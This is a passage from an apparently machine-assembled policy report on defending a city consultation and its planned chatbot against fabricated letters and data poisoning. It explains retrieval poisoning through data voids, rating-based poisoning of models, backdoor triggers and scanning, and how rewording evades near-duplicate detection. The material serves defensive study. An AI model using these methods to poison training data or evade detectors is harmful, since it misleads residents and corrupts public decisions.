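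Researchers disagree about how well it works. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, tested ten chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four, partly with NewsGuard's questions. The German broadcaster NDR ran a smaller check, which volny.centrum.cz describes. Demos, a British think tank, studied another Russian outlet under EU sanctions, and Lasi.lv's *Mākslīgā intelekta čatboti citē Kremļa propagandu* gives the results. The most recent test is GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026).

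| Test | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false stories from the network | Chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of answers |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts, giving 416 answers | 5% supported the claims, 8% cited the network |
| NDR | 30 queries | Chatbots cited the network twice |
| Demos | 50 stories from a different outlet | 17% of answers could help spread the claims, 52% rejected them |
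| GDI | Topics with little mainstream coverage | Two models repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of 128 answers each |

These figures measure different things, since an answer can cite a website to debunk it or repeat a false claim without citing anything. The choice of questions matters even more. Nobody has drawn a random sample of the questions people ask chatbots, so neither 5 percent nor 70 percent measures how often an ordinary user would encounter this material.

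Alyukov and colleagues criticise the NewsGuard audit for withholding its full list of prompts, using obscure questions and counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation among those that repeated it. According to The Decoder, the audit counted answers that identified the claim as disinformation separately, at 48 percent, and another 18 percent were inconclusive. But without the prompts and the coding rules, outsiders can't tell whether NewsGuard sorted the answers correctly. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, since alongside the audit it launched a service to protect language models from foreign influence.

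Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, subjects that reliable sources barely cover. A chatbot that searches the web for such a subject may find only the propaganda. All 34 answers that cited the network came from narrow prompts, some of them matched to stories that only Pravda sites carried. None came from the three prompts about well-known false claims. GDI's much higher figure fits this explanation, because GDI deliberately chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage.

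The evidence for data voids is stronger than the evidence against grooming. Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would produce citations across all kinds of prompts, but a sensible propagandist would target subjects that nobody else covers. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be doing this. Three broad prompts also provide little basis for comparison. A citation shows what a chatbot retrieved at the time, so it is weak evidence of what the model learned in training.

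Anyone relying on the newer figures should check which model produced them. In response to the Demos study, OpenAI said the model tested was no longer in use and had been available only to developers, not in ChatGPT.

A city's archive has many data voids, because hardly anyone writes about the details of a local car charge. Suppose the charge applies to vans, but an attacker plants 40 letters that mention in passing that vans are exempt. Only 15 genuine letters mention vans. The planted letters make up 0.4 percent of the archive but 73 percent of the letters that mention vans. A chatbot that retrieves five letters to answer a van driver's question will probably find more planted letters than genuine ones, and a driver who relies on its answer may get a fine.

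### Poisoning through ratings

The city's chatbot will probably have buttons for rating its answers, and the supplier may want to train on the ratings. Hershkovitz cites Microsoft's Tay chatbot of 2016 as an early case of users quickly changing a model's behaviour just by interacting with it. Ratings look safer because a user can only approve or disapprove of what the model has written.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed how an ordinary user might get around that restriction. The attacker words a question so that the model gives a chosen false answer about half the time, then approves that answer whenever it appears. The model's answers need to vary because the attacker can only approve a false answer the model actually gives, and a model that always gave it would have little left to learn. The researchers trained two models of about 7 billion parameters on a mix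 of these ratings and ordinary ones.

In the basic experiment, the attacker poisoned 200 of 2,000 ratings. Before training, the main model picked the false statement in 5 percent of two-choice questions about a made-up animal. After training, it did so in 51 percent, or 65 percent when the attacker had included the target question in the prompts. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34 percent to about 81 percent. The absolute number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, as it had for Souly and colleagues. A hundred poisoned ratings among 10,000 clean ones still produced a rate of 73 percent. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the attack.

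The results were much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. With up to 5,000 ratings, as many as 40 percent of them poisoned, it relied on what it had learned earlier and didn't state the false facts. With 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, the false claim appeared in 16 percent of answers. Insecure programming practices spread more easily, appearing in 60 percent of answers under the basic set-up. Hillel and colleagues suggest it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to make it contradict what it has learned.

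The training method probably matters too. Most of the experiments used KTO, which trains a model on single approvals and disapprovals. DPO trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. Hillel and colleagues call the effects of the two methods comparable, but the figures they give for DPO are only 11 percent on multiple-choice questions and 5 percent on open ones. They didn't train any commercial model this way, and they note that companies may have safeguards that outsiders can't test.

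Residents ask a chatbot open questions, so the weaker results are the better guide for the city. But a local chatbot may receive so few ratings that one person supplies a large share of them. If a false answer appears half the time, one person could approve it 200 times with about 400 prompts, which would take less than seven hours at one a minute. The city can avoid the problem by using ratings to choose which answers its staff should read, not to train the chatbot.

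### Controlling what goes into the training data

Content hashes protect a file against later changes only if the file was clean when it was hashed and nobody has tampered with the list of hashes. They take little computation, but at web scale a strict check loses a lot of data because it rejects even images that their owners have only resized. Carlini and colleagues found that 2.9 million of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A hash that tolerates small changes would keep more images, but attackers can design images to fool it.

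The city holds its own files, so it wouldn't lose any data this way. It should keep each file as it arrived, save a copy of any linked page the chatbot will learn from, and store the hashes where the people who edit the archive can't alter them. This would expose a letter that somebody changed later, but not the 40 letters on vans, which were false from the start.

Dated snapshots give people time to notice a problem before the data becomes permanent. Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikipedia either copy its articles in random order or hold each snapshot while trusted editors correct it. If vandalism takes an average of 2.5 hours to catch, copying in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90 percent of articles. Holding a snapshot for a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 percent. Both methods assume that someone is checking, so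 they work badly for articles with little activity and in languages with few editors. They are also weaker against an attacker with many accounts, who can restore a false edit each time an editor removes it.

The city won't train the chatbot for a year, so it loses almost nothing by waiting. It could freeze the archive a month or two after the consultation closes, remove letters whose supposed authors have disowned them, and date that version. But the extra time will achieve little unless the city assigns somebody to read the letters, because residents don't check one another's letters the way Wikipedia's editors check articles.

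Source records show where each item came from and how it entered the collection. *TildeOpen LLM* describes using them to remove websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, before training. GDI similarly suggests an exclusion list for chatbots that search the web. Filtering by source is fast even on billions of pages, but somebody has to keep the list current and handle complaints from listed sites. It also misses bad material that spreads to unlisted sites. Lawfare describes false stories that pass through so many outlets that AI systems pick them up elsewhere.

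A list of banned websites won't help the city, because every letter came through the same form. It would be more useful to record when each letter arrived, whether the sender confirmed an email address, whether the text came from the form or a file, and who has changed the letter's label since. These records won't identify a false letter by themselves, but if an official finds one, the city can use them to find others that arrived the same way and work out which versions of the chatbot were trained on them.

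Deduplication removes repeated texts, so that an article on 150 websites counts once. It is practical at web scale, and developers already do it for other reasons, but an attacker can defeat it by rewording each copy. It would probably have missed the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment, since each combined a different opening passage with different random tokens. The city also needs to keep its counts separate from its training data. If 800 people sign the same letter, the dashboard should count all 800, but the letter needs to appear only once in the chatbot's training data.

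### Looking for poison in texts and models

A poisoned text can look normal to a reader but produce unusual internal representations, the long lists of numbers that a model's layers compute as it processes a text. Similar texts tend to produce similar numbers. An outlier test records these numbers for every training example and flags examples that lie far from the rest or form a small group of their own. The test relies on poisoned examples sharing some unusual feature and on the model's representations capturing that feature.

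Screening a whole pretraining set with a model the same size as the one being trained would add about a third to the computation, because running a model over a text takes roughly a third of the computation of training on it. A smaller model would need less computation but might miss more. Screening 10,000 letters takes a negligible amount. The more serious problem is that attackers can write poisoned examples to look ordinary, and Hershkovitz reports that such examples are hard to detect by screening.

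Outlier tests also flag letters from honest people. The one letter about the dialysis clinic is an outlier, and so is a letter in Somali or one written in verse. If the city deleted outliers automatically, it would remove the arguments it most needs to read. The 40 letters on vans might form a small group, but so would letters from genuine van drivers who share a worry. The test can give an official a short list to read, but the official still has to compare the letters with the proposal.

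Tracing means looking for the training examples behind a bad answer. The simplest method is to search the training data for the same wording, which is fast once an index exists but fails when the model paraphrases. Influence methods estimate how much less likely the answer would have been without a given example. They need a separate calculation for each example, and their approximations become less reliable in large models. They also work poorly when hundreds of examples each contributed a little. Hershkovitz describes forensic attribution as immature and costly.

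The city can fairly easily trace chatbot errors that come from its own archive. If the chatbot tells someone that vans are exempt, an official can search for "van", find 55 letters and read them in an hour or two. To confirm the cause, the city can retrain the chatbot without the suspect letters and repeat the question, which is practical for a small fine-tuned model but not for one that took months to train. If the error came from the supplier's pretraining data, the city will probably have no way to trace it. A chatbot that uses retrieval is easier to investigate, because it can log which letters it used for each answer.

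Scanning a finished model for backdoors means searching for inputs that sharply change its behaviour. This relies on the defender knowing roughly what bad behaviour would look like and on the trigger being short. Even a three-token trigger has a million billion possibilities when the vocabulary is 100,000 tokens, so scanners use the model's internal numbers to guide the search. Suppliers often don't give customers access to those numbers.

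Testing a model with phrases that are similar but not identical to the trigger may not expose the poisoning either. In Souly and colleagues' tests, the poisoned models mostly behaved normally when given such phrases. A scan that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean.

If the poison came through the city's consultation, the trigger is somewhere in the archive, so the city knows where to look, unlike someone scanning an unfamiliar model. Suppose 2,000 distinctive phrases each appear in at least 20 letters. Software could ask the chatbot ten standard questions with each phrase added, 20,000 questions in all, and flag any phrase that changes the answers. This wouldn't find a backdoor in the supplier's original model, or one that needed two phrases together.

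It also wouldn't find the claim about vans, which has no trigger and makes the chatbot give the same wrong answer every time. Staff could catch that one by writing 50 questions about who pays, when and how much, and checking the chatbot's replies against the official scheme before launch and after every retraining. It would be safer still for the chatbot to take such facts only from the official scheme, and to use residents' letters only when somebody asks what residents think.

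## Detecting coordinated and fabricated submissions at scale

The city has no list of genuine letters to check submissions against, so an analyst has to work from indirect signs, such as letters that share wording, arrive together or come from accounts that behave alike. It makes sense to start with searches that software can run on every submission in minutes. Writing to the people named on the letters is much slower, so it can wait until the software has reduced the number of letters to check.

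### Near-duplicate search

Exact copies are easy to detect. Software computes a hash for each letter and groups the letters whose hashes match. Najera and colleagues used a slightly looser version to find form letters in a set of 1,260 comments on the food-aid rule. They converted the text to lower case, removed the punctuation and hashed only the first 500 characters. By this test, 475 comments matched one of nine templates. The method takes seconds, but changing one word in those 500 characters produces a different hash. It can also treat a letter as a copy when the signer kept the template's opening but added two pages of original text.

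*Finding Similar Items*, a textbook chapter on data mining, explains the standard way to find letters that are similar but not identical. Software cuts each text into shingles, overlapping sequences of characters or words. With three-word shingles, "the charge will hurt shops" becomes "the charge will", "charge will hurt" and "will hurt shops". The Jaccard similarity of two letters is the number of shingles they share divided by the number that appear in either. A 200-word letter with no repeated shingles has 198 of them. Changing one word in the middle alters three, so the new version shares 195 of 201 shingles with the original, a similarity of 0.97.

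Comparing full sets of shingles takes a lot of memory, so a method called MinHash replaces each set with a short signature. The software puts all the shingles in a random order and records which of each letter's shingles comes first. The probability that two letters give the same result equals their Jaccard similarity, because each shingle found in either letter is equally likely to come first, and the results match only if both letters contain the one that does. Repeating this with 100 random orders gives each letter a signature of 100 entries. The share of entries on which two signatures agree estimates the letters' similarity.

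Signatures are quick to compare, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of letters. The city's 10,000 responses make about 50 million pairs. At a microsecond each, comparing them takes less than a minute. The 22 million comments on net neutrality make about 242 trillion pairs, which would take nearly eight years. Banding avoids most of these comparisons. The software divides each signature into b bands of r entries, and compares two letters only if they agree on every entry in at least one band. For two letters with similarity s, the chance of this is:

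```
1 − (1 − s^r)^b
```

The table gives the results for 20 bands of five entries when someone changes words in a 200-word letter, spacing the changes so that each alters three shingles.

| Words changed | Similarity | Chance of catching the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.81 | over 99.9% |
| 22 | 0.50 | 47% |
| 33 | 0.33 | 8% |
| 54 | 0.10 | 0.02% |

An attacker who changes about one word in four will almost certainly keep any given pair of letters from matching. A language model usually changes more than that when it rewrites a letter in another person's voice.

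These chances are for a single pair. In a campaign of 2,000 letters that all had a similarity of 0.5 to one another, each letter would match about 940 others, so hardly any would go undetected at this stage. But analysts usually then check the candidates and discard the weaker matches. *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), an audit of rulemaking at the Environmental Protection Agency, used a cut-off of 0.7, which would have removed all 2,000 letters from the results. At that cut-off, 34.3 percent of the 6,513 comments it examined belonged to groups of near-identical texts, the largest with 608 members. The city could use a lower cut-off, but it would then also flag residents who had only quoted the same leaflet.

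*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) used a stricter test. It compared every pair of comments within a docket and kept those scoring above 0.90 on a similarity measure based on the insertions and deletions needed to turn one text into the other. The researchers then read all 47 near-duplicate pairs. In one pair, both comments contain the words "am an everyday American who" but describe different lines of work. They could come from two people who filled in a template or from one person who invented both.

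*DOCKET* used MinHash to find near-copies among 10.79 million comments from Regulations.gov. About 73 percent of the comments had no near-copy, while 424 groups of at least 1,000 comments each made up 20.3 percent of the total. The largest group had about 98,000 copies of one letter about a 2017 review of national monuments. *DOCKET* warns that some campaigns now use software that reorders sentences and swaps synonyms, which makes campaigns look smaller and independent comments more numerous. The 73 percent is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of comments that people wrote independently.

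Near-duplicate search saves reading time even when nobody has cheated, because staff need to read a shared argument only once. Duplicates are poor evidence of fraud, since 98,000 copies of a letter may well come from 98,000 people who agreed with it.

### Letters with the same meaning

An analyst can look for reworded letters by comparing their embeddings, the same kind of numerical representation used in the outlier test for poisoned data. Clustering software groups texts with similar embeddings, so it might put "my customers will go elsewhere" with "trade is bound to suffer", although they share no words.

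Embeddings alone are a fairly rough guide. *DOCKET* used them to match provisions, comments and agencies' replies, and got an F1 score of 0.49 on test pairs. Adding a model that read both texts of a pair together raised the score to 0.69. These scores don't carry over directly to detecting coordinated campaigns, because finding the reply to a comment is a different task from finding 500 letters by one author. *DOCKET* didn't attempt to find heavily paraphrased campaigns, and it describes doing so reliably as an open research problem.

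The city's main difficulty is that honest people often agree, and a better model wouldn't solve that. If 1,500 genuine residents and 2,000 fabricated ones all write that the charge will clean the air, the software will put them in a single cluster of 3,500. The analyst can look there for letters that make the same four points in the same order, which people writing independently seldom do. But residents who worked from a campaign's list of talking points would produce the same pattern.

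Clusters are useful for deciding which letters to read. An analyst who reads 20 letters from each cluster is more likely to notice an odd group than one who reads the same total number chosen at random, because large clusters would dominate a random sample.

### Timing and metadata

When and how letters arrive may also reveal that they are fabricated. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends looking for peaks of activity across many accounts, which can indicate automated scheduling or coordinated trolling by people.

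Suppose the city's 10,000 genuine responses arrive over 30 days, or about 14 an hour. If an attacker sends 2,000 fabricated responses in one eight-hour night, that adds 250 an hour, and anyone looking at a chart will notice. The same 2,000 responses spread evenly over the month would add fewer than three an hour. They would not show on an hourly chart, because random arrivals at 14 an hour typically vary by about four. Genuine responses also come in bursts, for instance after a radio interview or an email from a residents' association.

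Other metadata (information about a submission besides its content) includes the sender's internet address, the type of browser and the time spent on the form. A thousand similar letters from one computer are more suspicious than a thousand from different ones. But libraries and campaign platforms send many people's letters through one connection, and an attacker can pay to use many connections. Collecting more metadata also reduces privacy. A resident who wants to criticise the council anonymously may not respond if the form records her location.

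### Accounts that act alike

Researchers who study social media often compare accounts with one another instead of judging each by itself. As *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) describes, they begin by building a network that connects each account to the actions it took, such as sharing a particular link. They then use this to build a second network that directly connects accounts that took the same actions.

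*Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) describes the next steps. The analyst gives more weight to connections between accounts that repeatedly do the same thing, then uses software to look for tightly connected groups. The analyst can combine evidence from links, hashtags and other behaviour in one network or keep it in separate layers. Public ties, such as who follows whom, may not be enough, because people running a covert campaign have reason to hide their connections.

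The method assumes that genuine users differ in at least some of what they do. The city can test this assumption on its votes. Suppose 6,000 opponents of the charge all vote on the same 30 statements, and each statement splits them 80 percent to 20 percent. Any two of them then have a 68 percent chance of voting the same way on a given statement (0.8² + 0.2²). If their votes on different statements are independent, about one pair in 106,000 will match on all 30. Since 6,000 people make about 18 million pairs, the city should expect roughly 170 pairs who voted identically by chance.

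Two identical voting records aren't evidence of coordination, but forty can't plausibly be a coincidence. They could still come from real people who followed a campaign's voting guide. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes more generally that not all coordinated patterns come from manipulation.

Varied text doesn't always hide a botnet. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) examined accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts promoting cryptocurrency scams. Each account could look normal on its own, but the accounts posted and interacted in very similar ways. They also seemed to change their content more than people did. Human accounts tended to score between 0.1 and 0.3 on the study's measure of change, while the bots' scores varied more and went higher.

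This kind of analysis needs a history of actions for each account, and most people write to a consultation only once. In the city's system, only votes provide a long enough record for each person. For the letters, the analyst could combine weaker signs. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a system called FraudSquad, which adds text embeddings to a network of product reviews. It can pick out accounts that post at the same times and use similar machine-written phrasing.

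Published accuracy figures for bot detectors are often too high. Researchers commonly test detectors on known bots and randomly chosen users, many of whom rarely post, so a detector can score well just by recognising heavy use. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* recommends comparing bots with genuine users who post just as often. It also recommends training a detector on one election and testing it on later discussions, because detectors often fail as bots change. *TeleTwin* (2026) cites an experiment called BotSim, in which detectors trained on older data lost accuracy against a simulated botnet run by language models.

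### Detectors of AI-written text

An AI-text detector estimates whether a model wrote a passage. DetectGPT, an early example, makes slightly altered copies of the passage and uses a language model to calculate how probable each version is. Text from a model tends to become less probable after almost any change, because the model chose likely words. The probability of text written by a person drops less.

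*TeleTwin* notes that such detectors judge messages one at a time, so they don't measure coordination, and that their reliability is limited on short social media posts in several languages. Many consultation answers are just as short. Detectors could also wrongly flag text as machine-written when people write in a second language, because they may rely on common words and standard phrases.

The city can measure part of this risk itself. If it has letters from a 2015 consultation, it can run 300 of them through a detector, knowing that no chatbot wrote them. If the detector flags 15, it wrongly flags about 5 percent of human writing. The test should include enough letters from second-language writers to give a separate rate for them. To find out how many machine-written letters the detector catches, the city would need samples from current models and would have to repeat the test as models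 change.

Even a perfect AI-text detector could not separate fabricated submissions from genuine ones, because residents are free to use a chatbot too. Weixin Liang and colleagues' estimate for US consumer complaints suggests that such use is common. Suppose 1,800 of the city's 10,000 genuine respondents used a chatbot to write their letters, and an attacker used one to fabricate another 100. A perfect detector would flag all 1,900, and about 95 percent of them would be from genuine respondents. It would also miss any fabricated letter that the attacker wrote by hand.

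### Why most flagged responses can be genuine

Suppose the city has a detector that catches 90 percent of fabricated responses and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine ones. With 100 fabricated responses and 10,000 genuine ones, it flags 90 fabricated responses and 500 genuine ones. It classifies about 95 percent of all responses correctly, but about 85 percent of the 590 it flags are genuine.

The share of flagged responses that are fabricated depends on the base rate, meaning how common fabrication is among all responses. Genuine responses are much more common than fabricated ones, which lowers that share.

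| Fabricated responses | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged that are fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| 500 | 450 | 500 | 47% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 500 | 78% |

A supplier could test the same detector on equal numbers of genuine and fabricated letters and truthfully report that 95 percent of the letters it flagged were fabricated. The city should ask for the false positive rate and apply it to its own mix of genuine and fabricated responses. With 100 fabricated responses, that rate would have to fall from 5 percent to 0.9 percent for half of the flagged responses to be fabricated.

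The city could also require two detectors to agree. If the second had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, both would flag 81 fabricated responses and 25 genuine ones, so 76 percent of those flagged would be fabricated. But independence is hard to achieve, because two detectors that both look for predictable wording will probably make mistakes about the same people.

### What deletion does to the result

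If the city deletes every flagged response, the effect on the total depends on whose genuine responses it deletes. In this example, all 100 fabricated responses favour the charge, and true support is 40 percent.

| What the city does | In favour | Against | Measured support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 4,100 | 6,000 | 40.6% |
| Deletes flagged responses, with false positives spread evenly | 3,810 | 5,700 | 40.1% |
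| Deletes them, with all false positives among opponents | 4,010 | 5,500 | 42.2% |
| Deletes them, with all false positives among supporters | 3,510 | 6,000 | 36.9% |

The attack moves the result by 0.6 of a point. Deleting the flagged responses moves it by two or three points if the false positives are all on one side, and in that case the city would do better to leave the fabricated responses in.

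False positives can easily fall mostly on one side of a dispute, because the two sides often organise differently. In the grants rule docket that Marcum and Haddad analysed, most of the support but little of the opposition came from form letters. A filter that deleted near-duplicates would have removed most of the supporting comments without establishing that any were fraudulent.

A detector can harm one group without raising its overall false-positive rate. Suppose 1,000 of the city's residents write in a second language, and the detector wrongly flags 30 percent of them but only 2.2 percent of everyone else. That makes 300 false positives in the first group and about 200 in the second, so the overall rate is still 5 percent. Suppose also that 210 of the second-language letters, many from cleaners and hospital porters, say that the buses stop before their shifts end. Deleting the flagged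 letters would leave about 147 of these among 9,510 responses, or 1.5 percent. The city's summary includes only themes that reach 2 percent, so it would omit the complaint about night buses.

Andreu Perez and colleagues warn that using AI to remove comments may threaten a rule's legitimacy. In two randomised experiments, with 149 and 250 people, they tested how the public reacts to mass commenting and to an agency's use of AI to manage it. They found that using AI made no difference to people's attitudes. This is mildly reassuring, but samples this small could miss a modest effect, and participants were judging an agency's procedure, which is different from learning that a filter deleted their own comment.

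### Asking people whether they wrote

A more direct check is to ask the people named on a random sample of submissions whether they sent them. GAO did this in 2019, emailing more than 10,000 randomly selected commenters, according to Reg Report's *Did you say that?* (2019). GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2021) gives the results for ten agencies, covering rules that took comments between 2013 and 2017. Depending on the agency, an estimated 48 to 87 percent of commenters confirmed that they had sent the comment, and 5 to 30 percent said they hadn't. The margins of error were up to nine percentage points.

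*Public Comments In Federal Rulemaking* (GAO, 2021) describes a survey that asked people whether they had submitted the comments filed under their names. For the 2017 net neutrality docket, 63 percent confirmed that they had, 24 percent denied it and 13 percent couldn't remember. The New York Attorney General found that about 80 percent of the comments in that docket were fake. These findings could both be right, because GAO could only contact commenters who had left an email address, and at eight of the ten agencies most had not. Invented people also don't answer surveys, so the method is much better at finding stolen names than made-up ones.

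A survey of listed submitters can miss false submissions even if nobody denies writing their comment. If a city gets 60 replies and no denials, the rule of three puts the upper 95 percent limit on the share of false submissions at about 3/60, or 5 percent. In a consultation with 10,000 responses, that is about 500 false submissions. To lower the limit to 1 percent, the city would need 300 replies without a denial.

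Even the 5 percent limit holds only if the people who reply resemble those who don't. Suppose 2,000 of 12,000 responses are fabricated, with invented names and dead email addresses. The city writes to the senders of 300 randomly chosen responses, about 250 of whom are real. If 24 percent of the real senders answer, the city gets 60 replies and no denials, although a sixth of its responses are fabricated.

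In this case, about 50 of the city's emails would bounce, which would give it a clue. It should therefore record bounced emails separately from unanswered ones. An attacker who controls the mailboxes could answer yes to every email, so some of the sample is worth checking by post or telephone. Writing within a week also makes it harder to blame a denial on forgetfulness, as CiviClick's chief executive did in Southern California.

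When people are asked to confirm a comment sent in their name, the wording of the question affects what a yes means. The Los Angeles Times reports that the air district asked people whether they had submitted a comment or authorised someone else to send one. Someone who once ticked a box letting a group speak for her could answer yes without having seen the letter. The city could show people the letter and ask whether they had approved that text.

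Surveys work better with a detector. A random sample of 60 from all 10,100 responses would include, on average, fewer than one of the 100 fabricated ones, while a random sample of 60 from the 590 flagged responses would include about nine. The city should also sample the unflagged responses, because otherwise it can't learn what the detector misses.

Agencies told GAO that looking into commenters' identities could discourage people from commenting freely. Sampling reduces this problem because the city has to contact only a few hundred people and can explain that it chose them at random. Contacting only flagged people would be harder to justify to a resident who was flagged because of her English.

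### Proposals for continuous monitoring

Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms and regulators continuously scan live traffic for coordination that is unlikely to arise by chance, instead of looking for it after the event. One part of the system would look for emerging groups of accounts, and another would track topics and flag when many accounts change their views together. Public dashboards would show the findings, and the system would need a democratic mandate and independent audits to prevent misuse.

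They also propose optional "AI shields", programs on a user's device that label or hide posts likely to come from a swarm of AI personas. Scoring the posts on the device would keep the user's reading private. A third proposal is an AI Influence Observatory, backed by the United Nations, that would combine anonymised signals from platforms and AI companies with reports from civil society groups, issue quick warnings and keep a searchable database of verified incidents. Its board would include rotating delegates from member states, independent technologists, data engineers and watchdog groups.

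Schroeder and colleagues propose building all of these and don't point to one in operation. Some smaller efforts overlap with their proposals. France has VIGINUM, the agency that exposed the Pravda network, and the Cambridge team's index tracks the price of fake accounts daily. *TeleTwin* is a simulation of discussion on Telegram in which researchers know which channels are coordinated, so they can measure how many a detector finds. Schroeder and colleagues also suggest something similar, testing detectors against simulated swarms before each election.

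Access to data is the main obstacle. Detecting coordination requires records of what each account did and when, and platforms hold those records. An observatory that received only anonymised signals would have to trust what each platform reported about its users, and would find it hard to link one operation's activity across several platforms. With fuller data it could check those reports and make those links, but it would also hold a record of political speech that many governments would like to see. Some states with delegates on the board might be running influence operations themselves.

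Continuous monitoring also has a base-rate problem. Suppose a platform scans a million groups of accounts a day, of which 100 are hostile. A detector that catches 90 percent of the hostile groups and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest would raise about 1,090 alarms a day, roughly 1,000 of them false. Schroeder and colleagues accept that some genuine users will be mistaken for bots, and that people will use such accusations to discredit opponents. A public dashboard of unverified alarms would supply material for these accusations and show attackers which of their accounts had gone undetected.

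A monitor for social media would also miss most attacks on consultations, because those attacks go through a government form. A monitor for consultations would need to compare submissions across many agencies, for example to find the same name on letters from several states. Outsiders can already do some of this with public records. *DOCKET* combines 42.3 million comments from 16 federal systems, which outsiders can search for shared text.

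Public records, however, leave out much of what an analyst would want. When an agency posts only one example of a campaign's letter, outsiders can't measure the full campaign. Regulations.gov never publishes some details about a comment and publishes others only if the agency chooses. Any wider monitor would therefore depend on GSA and the individual agencies to run it or share their records. For now, the city holds more evidence about its own consultation than any outside monitor could get, as long as it keeps the arrival times and bounced emails after the consultation closes.

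## Choosing controls, testing them and recording the remaining risk

Arrival times and bounced emails help the city find suspicious responses, but they don't stop those responses from affecting the result. A control can do that by keeping attackers out, limiting the effect of any one submission, or making distortion visible afterwards.

Controls that keep attackers out burden honest respondents the most, even if nobody attacks. Suppose the city demands an identity document, which stops 90 percent of fabricated responses. It also puts off 5 percent of the charge's opponents and 15 percent of its supporters, who are less likely to have a driving licence. If nobody attacks, 3,400 supporters and 5,700 opponents remain, and measured support falls from 40 percent to 37.4. Against 2,000 fabricated responses, the check is well worth having, because the dashboard shows 38.7 percent support instead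 of 50. But it makes that figure more accurate only if the attacker would have sent more than about 400 fabricated responses.

Because the city doesn't know how many fabricated responses to expect, it should start with limits on what a submission can do. These limits change how staff handle letters more than how residents send them. Checks made afterwards burden respondents even less, but they may come too late for the councillors' vote.

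### Identity checks and proof of personhood

The weakest check is a test for automated programs. When GSA relaunched Regulations.gov in 2021, it announced that reCAPTCHA would admit only "real people", but a real person with a list of stolen names can pass the test. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, cites research finding that the test still creates obstacles for people with visual impairments, and notes that it collects data about users.

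Stronger checks ask for more, and each puts off different people.

| Check | What it shows | What the city learns | Who may drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link sent by email | Someone controls the mailbox | An email address | People without email |
| Code sent by text message | Someone controls the phone number | A phone number | People who share a phone or have none |
| Code posted to a home | Someone gets mail at the address | A home address | Homeless residents, people who respond on the last day |
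| Identity document | A document exists in that name | Legal name, date of birth, often a photograph | People without papers, people who fear exposure |
| Proof of personhood | The holder has enrolled as one person | Ideally, only a code | People without a suitable phone, people who won't enrol |

Proof of personhood is a way to show that an account belongs to a person who has not already registered, without revealing who that person is. An issuer checks a resident once, perhaps in an office or by scanning her irises, as the company World does. If she hasn't enrolled before, the issuer puts a credential containing a secret number on her phone.

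When she responds to the consultation, her phone combines the secret number with the consultation's name to produce a code. The phone sends this code with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the code came from a valid credential without showing which one. If she responds twice, the codes match and the city counts her once. In another consultation her phone produces a different code, so nobody can use the codes to link her responses.

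This guards against double counting with much less loss of privacy than a passport check, provided the issuer doesn't keep records that identify her. It doesn't show that she lives in the city or that the opinion is hers. A campaign firm could pay real people to lend it their credentials.

The enrolment check can also exclude people by mistake. An issuer that relies on irises or faces has to compare each newcomer with everybody already enrolled. If two strangers have a one in ten million chance of matching and a million people have enrolled, about one newcomer in ten will falsely match someone. The issuer then needs a much more accurate test, or staff who can settle disputes.

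In a consultation on a charge for cars, the city could ask everyone to confirm an email address and offer to post them a code to confirm their postal address. The dashboard would show support among all respondents and, separately, among those with a confirmed postal address. If the figures were 50 percent and 41 percent, staff should investigate the gap, but they shouldn't discard the unconfirmed responses just because of it. Commuters who live outside the city will pay the charge too, and many of them may not bother with a posted code.

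The Brennan Center recommends collecting as little personal data as possible, deleting it periodically and offering other ways to respond for people who can't use the online system. The city could offer paper forms in libraries and a telephone line. Deleting data early would make a later investigation harder, so the city should store contact details separately from the letters and delete them once the deadline for legal challenges has passed.

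### The removal of the federal filing tool

Closing a route completely can remove a safeguard. In August 2025 GSA removed the POST API, which it had promoted as a protection against fraud. GSA said in 2021 that the tool would let it trace a comment filed under a false name to the organisation that submitted it. An official said of the old system, "Right now we simply don't know the source of these comments." Regulations.gov had already tightened controls on an earlier interface in 2018, when it limited each organisation to one account and required approval, as Sunlight Foundation's *In the wake of fraudulent comments, Regulations.gov revises API policy* (2018) reports.

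GSA required each organisation to give its address, telephone number and tax number, and used these to verify that the organisation existed. The organisation also had to certify that, to the best of its knowledge, the comments came from real people. GSA could disable the access key of anyone who broke the terms. It also limited filing to 50 requests a minute and 500 an hour.

That limit would have ruled out the largest one-day campaigns. According to 404 Media's *The Government Just Made it Harder for The Public to Comment*, the campaign group Fight for the Future collected more than 1.6 million net neutrality comments in 2017 and filed them with the FCC in one day. At 500 an hour, filing them would have taken more than 133 days. But somebody could still have filed 2,000 false comments in four hours, so the limit alone would do little to protect a consultation as small as the city's.

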